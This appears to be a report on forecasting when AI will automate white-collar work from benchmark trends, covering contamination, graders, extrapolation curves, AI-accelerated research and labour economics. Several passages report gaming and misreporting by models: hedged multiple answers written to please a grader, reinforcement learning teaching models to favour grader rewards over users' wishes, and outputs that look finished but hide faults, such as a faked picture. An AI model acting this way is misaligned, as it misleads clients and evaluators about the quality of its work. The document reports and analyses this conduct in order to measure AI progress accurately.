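The model had trained only on law, consulting and corporate finance, yet it also improved in medicine. In one diagnostic write-up, the original model recommended a colonoscopy without mentioning biopsies and left out some veins that needed scanning, while the trained model included both details. Its APEX score in finance fell slightly, even though it had trained on that field. The training seems to have taught general habits, such as keeping track of details, more than knowledge of particular fields.

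The GDPval result comes from a single run. If the two scores were independent, the 7.7-point gain would have a margin of error of about nine points. Both models were tested on the same tasks, which probably narrows that margin.

Surge AI has found similar effects. In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support organisation. Its pass rate on unseen tasks in that simulation rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it improved on outside tests. In another experiment, Surge AI trained a model on a collection named after Toolathlon and reported gains on Toolathlon and two other tests. The company considers all three tests separate from the training data, but the name suggests that the collection was modelled on Toolathlon, so the other two results are better evidence.

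These results make it unlikely that training toward the tests teaches only test-taking. But they come from companies that sell training data, and they show gains on other tests rather than on work for clients.

The size of the gain also depends on the measure. *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, from the legal-software company Harvey, reports that a model trained for Harvey's own test met 91.3% of the rubric requirements, more than any other available model, but met every requirement on only 12.6% of tasks.

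If even a small part of a model's improvement on a test doesn't carry over to other work, the projected automation date can shift considerably. Suppose a model passes half of a test's tasks and its log-odds of success rise by 0.9 a year, but 0.3 of that rise applies only to the test. If the trend continued, the model would reach 95% on the test in 3.3 years, but it would take 4.9 years to reach 95% on equally hard work outside the test, starting from the same 50%.

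### Companies that sell both tests and training data

Mercor licenses more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields, written by the same network of experts that writes its tests. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, describes that network as a source of experts for AI companies that need help training their models. Surge AI published its tax test in October 2026 on a website that also offers ready-made data and training services. Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, also supplies training data.

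These companies benefit if ordinary models score poorly, which suggests the models need more data, and if scores rise after training, which suggests the data works. They therefore have reason to favour tests on which scores start low and rise quickly, a pattern that would lead a forecaster to predict an early automation date.

A commercial interest doesn't prove that the results are biased, and a company could lose customers by publishing misleading scores. Mercor withdrew scores that it considered inflated. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they test their own models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in OpenAI's original GDPval results.

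### Answers that please the grader

Some models gave several answers to one question on APEX-Agents. This is a documented case of models writing for the grader, because a client would have had to work out which answer to use.

Bennett and colleagues built a stricter judge using 1,407 hand-labelled grading decisions. It caught far more of these hedged answers but also wrongly rejected more correct ones (8.0% compared with 5.3%). Some older models lost more than 20% of their score under the new judge, while most of the newest lost nothing, so on the revised test the lenient judge would have made progress look slower than it was. But the models had been warned not to hedge, and the newer ones may have followed that instruction better.

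In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reinforcement learning can teach models to favour what their grader rewards over what users or developers want.

### Why an AI judge overrated the newest models

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. It opens the AI's deliverable and the freelancer's in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's pass mark so that it matched human graders on four older systems, whose combined acceptance rate was 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

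| System | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

People accepted only 15 of GPT-5.5's projects, while the judge passed 43, so at least 28 of the judge's passes were wrong. At least 25 of its passes for Opus 4.8 were wrong by the same comparison. From the older systems to Opus 4.8, the log-odds of acceptance rose by about 1.0 in people's grades and 1.9 in the judge's, so relying on the judge would make progress look almost twice as fast.

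The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it, including operating professional software. For example, to discover that the 3D model behind GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture was misshapen, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the shape. Current models often can't operate such software reliably.

This also explains why the error appeared only on the newest models. Older systems often submitted work with faults that a judge needs little skill to spot. Newer models produce more work that looks finished but has hidden faults. Matching the total number of passes on older work couldn't correct for this, because wrong passes and wrong rejections could cancel out in the total.

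The judge still ranked the systems in much the same order as human graders, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). It is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how much work clients would accept.

GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of the problem. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. On evenly matched work with no ties, two graders choosing at random would agree half the time, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the experts' 21-point advantage over chance.

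The automated grader was based on GPT-5 and did worse at grading work from capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own work. Both human and automated graders showed the most agreement on work from weaker models, because it was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Scores are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, whose results matter most to forecasters.

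### Comparing public tasks with new ones

Keeping tasks private, as the Remote Labor Index does with most of its tasks, is the simplest protection against leaks. But a developer can still train toward the test by building similar tasks from its public description.

Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval and compared scores on them with scores on the public set, which is a direct check for leaked tasks and training toward the test. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, an AI judge grades both sets, and Mercor leaves out seven public tasks that require judging video or archive files. The scores are therefore not comparable with OpenAI's win rates.

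| Model | Public tasks | New tasks | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 | 1.25 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 | 1.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 | 1.44 |

Harder tasks could explain the overall drop, but they should lower every model's log-odds by about the same amount, and Fable 5 lost only about half as much as the others. It scored lowest on the public tasks and highest on the new ones. Contamination or target training may have raised the other four models' public scores, or something else may have held Fable 5 back on that set. In a later listing by Mercor, Gemini 4 Argon also dropped relatively little, from 85.9% to 76.4% on 132 new tasks.

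Models with similar scores on a test's public questions can score very differently on new ones. In Mercor's comparison on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the public questions and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.8%. On the new questions, they scored 73.0% and 48.2%.

A better check would include a model from before the public tasks came out. Suppose such a model passes 50% of the public tasks and 40% of the new ones, so the new set is harder by 0.41 in log-odds. A later model that passes 85% of the public tasks should pass about 79% of the new ones. If it passes only 70%, the nine-point shortfall suggests it had an advantage specific to the public tasks.

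Human scores can serve the same purpose. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly a decade old, and its 2026 sequel, which models have had less exposure to. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, while top human players won an estimated 85% and 95%. The sequel was easier by about 1.2 in log-odds for people and 1.0 for Astra. Because these gains are similar, Astra's greater exposure to the older game seems to have helped it little.

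## Straight lines, curves and the dates they produce

Even with clean, comparable scores, a forecaster has to choose which curve to use to extend them, and this choice alone can move a predicted date by years.

### Extending two scores from the Remote Labor Index

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% at the end of October 2025 and 15.8% at the start of July 2026, eight months later. Many curves pass exactly through two points. Three common ones give these dates for reaching 50%:

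- **A straight line in percentage points.** The rate rose by 13.3 points, or 1.66 a month. The remaining 34.2 points would take 20.6 months, until March 2028.
- **Constant doubling.** The rate grew 6.3-fold, so it doubled about every three months. Getting from 15.8% to 50% takes 1.66 doublings, or five months, until December 2026.
- **A straight line in log-odds.** The log-odds rose from −3.66 to −1.67, or 0.249 a month. A rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, so the remaining 1.67 would take 6.7 months, until late January 2027.

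The next table extends each curve further. Its last row uses the threshold model, in which average quality rises steadily toward a fixed pass mark.

| Curve | 50% | 90% | Passes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | March 2028 | March 2030 | September 2030 |
| Constant doubling | December 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| Straight line in log-odds | January 2027 | October 2027 | Never |
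| Steadily rising quality | March 2027 | February 2028 | Never |

These dates illustrate how sensitive the method is to the choice of curve. They are not forecasts.

Constant doubling and a straight line in log-odds give similar dates for 50% because odds and percentages are almost the same when success is rare. Their dates for 90% are eight months apart because each gain in log-odds adds fewer percentage points at that level. Constant doubling can't continue past March 2027, when the rate would reach 100%. A new round of grading could rule it out sooner, since it implies a rate of about 50% in early December 2026.

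### Starting from a different score

Choosing another starting point changes the dates again. The second row below starts in mid-February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 4.17% by that month. The third row keeps the original 2.5% but dates it to June 2025, when Manus produced most of its deliverables, and dates Fable 5's score to June 2026, when the model was released.

| Starting score | 50%, line in percentage points | 50%, constant doubling | 50%, line in log-odds |
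|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, October 2025 | March 2028 | December 2026 | January 2027 |
| 4.17%, February 2026 | August 2027 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| 2.5%, June 2025 | January 2029 | January 2027 | April 2027 |

For 90%, the same nine combinations give dates from December 2026 to January 2032.

Chance variation in the scores adds more uncertainty. With the original dates and the ends of each score's 95% interval, a line in log-odds would reach 50% in October 2026 if it rose from 1% to 21%, and in November 2027 if it rose from 5% to 12%. Both cases are extreme, because they require one score to be well above its true value by chance and the other well below.

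### The same problem on GDPval

Straight-line projections fail sooner when scores are already high, because scores can't exceed 100%. Wins plus ties on GDPval rose from 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 to 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December, or 5.8 points a month. At that pace, the score would have passed 100% in May 2026. If it had instead kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would have passed 100% in March. GPT-5.5 actually scored 84.9% in April.

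A line in log-odds through the win rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 would reach 95% in autumn 2026. OpenAI's launch announcements have stopped featuring them, so that prediction is hard to check.

### Reasons progress could fall below the line

**Record scores can overstate ability.** Forecasters often plot only models that set a new record, and some records are partly luck. If five equally good models would each succeed on 10% of projects in the long run, the best of them would score about 12% on average in a test of 240 projects. Luck raises every point on the chart by a similar amount if the number of models tested stays the same, but it makes the trend too steep if companies test more models each year.

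**A better setup may give only a one-time gain.** Suppose the new setup behind the July scores on the Remote Labor Index produced half of the rise in log-odds since October 2025, and only the other half continued. The line in log-odds would then reach 50% in August 2027 and 90% in February 2029.

**Some tasks may stay out of reach.** Suppose a fifth of the projects need a skill that AI won't acquire for many years, while the log-odds of success on the rest rise steadily. The curve through the same two scores would reach 50% in February 2027, less than a month later than before, but it would never reach 90%. Scores as low as 15.8% are therefore almost no help in determining whether such a ceiling exists.

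**Computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023.** In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin.

Most scores from professional work date from after 2023, so their trends already include much of this slower growth. Adjusting an extrapolation for the whole slowdown would count much of it twice. A further slowdown would be a better reason to expect slower progress, though developers could partly offset it with better algorithms.

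**Reinforcement learning may be running out of room to grow.** *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, estimated that software time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending.

If a developer's total computing power triples every year and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years, computing for reinforcement learning grows 450-fold, or about 21-fold a year. After that, raising the share to 100% would add only one more doubling beyond the growth in total computing power. METR's November 2026 estimate was still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared in its data.

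**Developers could also slow down deliberately.** *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its work on AI capabilities so that safety measures could catch up. A curve fitted to past scores can't predict whether companies will do that.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

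Forecasters have also extended trends too cautiously. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest software time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40 hours.

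In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure horizons that long. She pointed out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, four of them reliably.

She also gave a reason progress might be faster than the trend. A month's work is easier to divide among people than a one-hour bug fix. If AI could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some AI systems could act as managers and split larger projects among others. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

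METR's November figure, based on newer tasks, was 27 hours. This was above the unadjusted trend and close to Cotra's January forecast, but far below her March revision.

The revision probably relied too much on one measurement. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein warning that it was "extremely noisy". At METR's later doubling time of 3.6 months, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to almost 70 hours by November. A 5.3-hour horizon, the bottom of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, would have grown to about 30 hours, much closer to the result.

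### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Progress can also outpace a trend when AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

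The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The last column applies each ratio to a milestone that was three years away at the old pace.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 19 months |
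| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 13 to 24 months |
| Range from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 12 to 33 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 26 months |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to less well-defined work, and Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated.

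Even a true doubling in speed wouldn't justify halving the time to every predicted date. The faster period began in October 2025, the month of the first Remote Labor Index score, and an Anthropic model set the July 2026 record. A line through those two scores already includes whatever speed-up affected freelance work. Halving would make more sense for forecasts based on older data, such as the MIT survey, which stops at models from August 2025.

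Outsiders can't fully check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help competitors. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny.

The cause of the speed-up is less certain than its size. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

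### Whether the speed-up will compound

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
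2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of work multiplied by computing power. With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much.

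Anthropic employees informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits her estimate. But self-reports are weak evidence, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. If computing power mattered more, researchers would need a larger speed-up to produce the same progress, and AI would have more trouble speeding up progress further.

Faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Any line fitted to past scores would then greatly underestimate the pace of progress. But in her third step, AI's help also has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, which works against the compounding.

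The alternative to acceleration is a one-time jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the acceleration convincing but accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos was released, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled out a single jump.

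The difference between a single jump and a steeper slope matters more for distant dates. If the Remote Labor Index follows a straight line in log-odds, a single jump of one unit of log-odds would bring every later date forward by four months. Doubling the slope from July 2026 onward would bring the 50% date forward by about three months and the 90% date by about eight.

### Whether other developers have sped up

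A faster pace at Anthropic does not necessarily mean that the best available AI is improving twice as fast. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. The overall frontier did not speed up twice, because OpenAI had already raised the frontier's pace before Anthropic took the lead. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same kind of training later than OpenAI did.

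The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even when no single company's does. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose.

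Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

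A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI helping researchers design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old pace. More frequent releases don't show that progress has sped up, because each new model could bring a smaller improvement.

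An employer can buy whichever company's model is best, so the all-developer estimate of 1.4 is more relevant to automation dates than Anthropic's 1.9. But the 1.4 estimate covers mostly well-specified tasks.

### Testing a curve on past scores

A flexible curve can fit old scores closely by following their random ups and downs, and then predict new ones badly. A better test is to hide the later scores and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which shoots up to infinity at a fixed date:

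1. Fit each curve to the earliest scores, using at least four or five.
2. Predict the later scores and record the errors. Epoch AI decided beforehand to focus on predictions up to six months ahead.
3. Add the next score to the data, fit the curves again and repeat.
4. Leave out individual scores to check whether the same curve still wins.

Epoch AI found that a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, best predicted progress on three of four measures of AI ability. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The findings held when Epoch AI changed which models it included, so they don't depend on plotting only record-setting models.

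Tests of professional work have too few comparable scores for the full procedure. A rough version draws each curve through two older scores and predicts the next one:

| Score to predict | Line in percentage points | Constant doubling | Line in log-odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, April 2026 | 94% | 106% | 87% | 84.9% |
| WorkBench, June 2026 | 94% | 96% | 91% | 97.7% |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 15.8% |

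The GDPval prediction uses Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2, the WorkBench prediction uses GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the last row uses Manus and Claude Opus 4.6.

None of the three curves predicted best on every benchmark. The line in log-odds came closest on GDPval but did worst on WorkBench, where leaked tasks may have helped the newest model. Constant doubling came closest on WorkBench, although it would have passed 100% three months later, so a good prediction doesn't prove that a curve has the right shape. On the Remote Labor Index, a forecaster in February using any of the three curves would have predicted about half the actual score or less, though the new setup may explain part of that error.

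A curve's success at predicting scores over six months is also weak evidence that it can predict a date several years away. A forecaster who needs such a date should give the dates from every plausible curve that predicted past scores about equally well, and say how far a possible ceiling or change of pace would move those dates.

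## From completed tasks to automated occupations

Extending a trend in test scores gives the date when AI would reach a certain score. Whether an occupation would be automated by then depends on what the test leaves out and on what "automated" means.

### Four events that a date might refer to

A forecast that AI will automate bookkeeping by a certain year could refer to any of these events:

1. **AI can do most of the tasks.** Given the right files, it can reconcile an account or prepare a month's statements to an acceptable standard.
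2. **AI can do the whole job unsupervised.** It also chases missing receipts, notices that a supplier has billed twice and knows when to ask the owner.
3. **Employers hand the work over.** Businesses stop paying a person to keep or check the books.
4. **Employment falls.** Fewer people work as bookkeepers.

Test scores are mainly evidence about whether AI can do the tasks. The other events may not follow in this order. Employment may fall early, because a company that needs fewer bookkeeping hours can leave a vacancy unfilled long before AI can do the job alone. An owner might also hand the books to AI too soon, because it is cheap and its mistakes take a year to show up. Two forecasters may therefore agree about the technology but give dates five years apart, if one is predicting when AI can do the tasks and the other when bookkeepers lose their jobs.

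### What the tests leave out

In their February 2026 review, Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful as scores rose on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and the original version of APEX-Agents. They doubted that higher scores would show that AI could automate whole professions, because the benchmarks' tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
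|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Real freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Questions to the client | None | None | None |
| Feedback on drafts | None | None | None |

Scores on all three tests have risen since, but the argument is about what the tasks contain, so higher scores don't answer it.

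**Finding out what the client wants** is often part of the job, because clients leave things out or change their minds. Some newer tests include this. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), an AI system has to build a customer service agent for a client who holds some of the necessary facts. In one run, for a retailer, the client held 19 such facts. GPT-5.6 Sol interviewed the client and built the agent. The agent then failed the model's own test, which exposed a fault in the client's software. The model submitted its work after 18 minutes. This single run shows that a test can require models to ask the right questions, but not how often they do.

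**Gathering context** is partly covered by APEX-Agents. In one task, the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law, using folders that also contain another client's files and other countries' privacy laws. None of the three tests includes a company's wider policies and strategy, which an employee learns over months. Models may also be poor at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a test in which models play the same long board game repeatedly. They played reasonably well from the start but improved little, if at all, with practice.

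**Working with other people** is almost absent from the tests. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 tests of AI agents with O*NET's descriptions of US occupations. It estimates that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the test examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. GDPval was the broadest test, but its public tasks covered only 47.8% of the fields of work and 58.5% of the skills. The comparison dates from March 2026, so it doesn't include newer tests such as GDPx.

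**Answering for the result** is a part of professional work that tests don't cover. A bookkeeper who gets the figures wrong has to explain the mistake, correct it and perhaps compensate the client. A licensed professional must also sign some documents, such as audit reports. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but that alone would not settle who is responsible for them.

These omissions don't show that AI would fail at the missing parts. Some may be easier than the deliverables, since a model that can write a market report can probably also ask who will read it. One way to test them is to give AI a whole business to run. Epoch AI points to Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and expects more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. A few case studies could show that AI can do a whole job but would not provide enough scores to fit a trend.

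### What happens when AI takes over 70% of the hours

Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 28 hours of a 40-hour week, and the other 12 hours still need a person. Even if the AI's share takes no human time at all, each worker can produce at most 40/12, or 3.3 times, as much as before. If AI takes over a share a of the hours, the limit is:

maximum output per worker = 1 / (1 − a)

If AI does 90% of the hours of work in an occupation, output per worker can rise to at most 10 times its current level. At 99% the limit is 100 times, so automating the last few tasks raises the limit far more than automating the first few. An occupation can qualify for GDPval with only 60% of its tasks digital. If those tasks also took up 60% of the hours, AI that passed all of them would raise output per worker to at most 2.5 times its current level.

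Checking the AI's work lowers the limit. On GDPval's public tasks, reviewing a deliverable took 27% as long as producing one by hand. At that rate, the worker in the example would spend about 7.6 hours checking work that used to take 28 hours to produce, and could produce only about twice as much as before.

The effect on employment depends on how much more work customers buy when it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a 1% cut in price raises sales by about 0.5%. The next table uses the 3.3-fold limit and assumes that wages stay the same, AI costs nothing and prices fall in proportion to the labour needed.

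| Elasticity of demand | Work sold, compared with before | Employment, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 55% |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 100% |
| 1.5 | 6.1 times | 183% |

Bookkeeping may belong near the top of the table, because a small business needs only one set of accounts however cheap they are. Software may belong nearer the bottom, because people might want many more programs if each cost less.

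With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would keep growing as AI took over more of the job, reaching more than three times its original level when AI did 90% of the work. It would then fall to zero if AI learned to do the rest. Growing employment in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that full automation is far away.

The example also assumes that the job stays the same. Epoch AI expects the work to shift toward whatever AI still can't do. For instance, if a model wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would then be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Forecasters who reduce a job to one activity therefore tend to predict dates that are too early.

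### Why it matters which tasks AI takes over

AI could take over the same share of tasks in two occupations and raise pay in one while lowering it in the other. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to how hard the remaining tasks are. They assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks, and that experts can do simple work but less skilled workers can't do expert work.

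If automation removes the simple tasks, the job that remains is harder. Fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. Computers took over routine work from two kinds of clerk, with opposite results:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
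| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping tasks but kept problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications but kept counting and stocking tasks.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea more widely by comparing lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They estimated the expertise each task required from how rare and specialised its wording was. Wages and employment moved in the predicted directions across 303 occupations.

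They acknowledge that each accounting clerk may instead have become so productive that customers needed fewer clerks, as in the top rows of the elasticity table. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above one. They also found that the number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment shrinking in occupations that lost tasks and growing in those that gained them. If AI removed many expert tasks at once, the loss of work could therefore outweigh the entry of new workers.

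Thompson gives taxi drivers as an example in an MIT Sloan article. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of local streets, and then their pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Ride-hailing apps also made it easier to become a driver, so navigation was probably not the only cause.

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. A test score can't show which outcome to expect, because the 70% of an occupation's tasks that AI passes could be the simplest or the most expert. The reasoning also stops applying once AI can do the whole job, because no tasks are left to protect workers' pay.

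### How quickly employers would hand work over

Most people who use AI at work still use it for only part of a task, according to polling by Epoch AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed US jobs was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*). In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.

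Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask how such delays could be shortened.

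The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay likens AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, as Patwardhan and colleagues also point out.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. In one of their experiments, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. This gap is a reason to expect capable AI later, while slow organisations are a reason to expect a long wait between its arrival and its widespread use. A forecaster who counts slow uptake as evidence for both delays would predict dates that are too late.

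The main reply is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can adapt to a workplace by itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters, not cautious institutions, will set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were slow to adopt specialised software for predicting sepsis, one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Those doctors still made the decisions, so the figure shows that assistance can spread quickly but is little evidence of how soon employers would do without the professional.

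The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the reply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). An AI worker with humanlike abilities could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. The company could then copy a worker it already trusted, without the usual risk of a bad hire. Companies hire people all the time, so Patel thinks they would adopt such AI even faster. He concludes that adoption has been slow because models lack important abilities, not because companies are slow to change.

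If Patel is right, employers would adopt AI that could do a whole job sooner than the history of electricity and computers suggests. But his argument doesn't necessarily mean that jobs will be automated soon. In December 2025 he thought that models still couldn't reliably learn on the job, and that it might take another five to ten years before they could do so as well as humans.

Agents that gather their own context would remove only some of the delay between AI becoming capable of a job and taking it over. They could shorten training and the work of connecting AI to a company's systems, but patients in a drug trial would still take as long to recover, and the law would still require a person to sign certain audit reports. An internal research department could therefore hand over its work soon after AI becomes capable of it, while a hospital could take much longer.

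Patel and Kapoor's group would expect different outcomes once models first learn well on the job. Companies should start handing whole jobs to AI soon after those models appear if missing abilities are the main obstacle, but most workers would still be using AI for parts of tasks several years later if the main obstacle is organisations.

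## Published dates for automating white-collar work

Published dates for automating white-collar work range from 2026 into the 2030s, but few refer to the same event. Some come from curves fitted to test scores, others from forecasters' judgment, and the best known from interviews with leaders of AI companies.

### Extending METR's trend to a month of work

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ask whether companies will use AI to build software that they now buy. As part of their answer, they extended METR's time horizons to much longer tasks:

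1. They took the 50% and 80% horizons of frontier models from METR's version 1.1. They left out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable.
2. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons, once for models released since 2019 and once for models released since 2023.
3. They extended both lines to tasks that take a skilled person a working week (40 hours), month (167 hours) or year (2,000 hours).
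4. They repeated the fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the models and reported the middle 90% of the resulting dates.

| Task length and success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Week, 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
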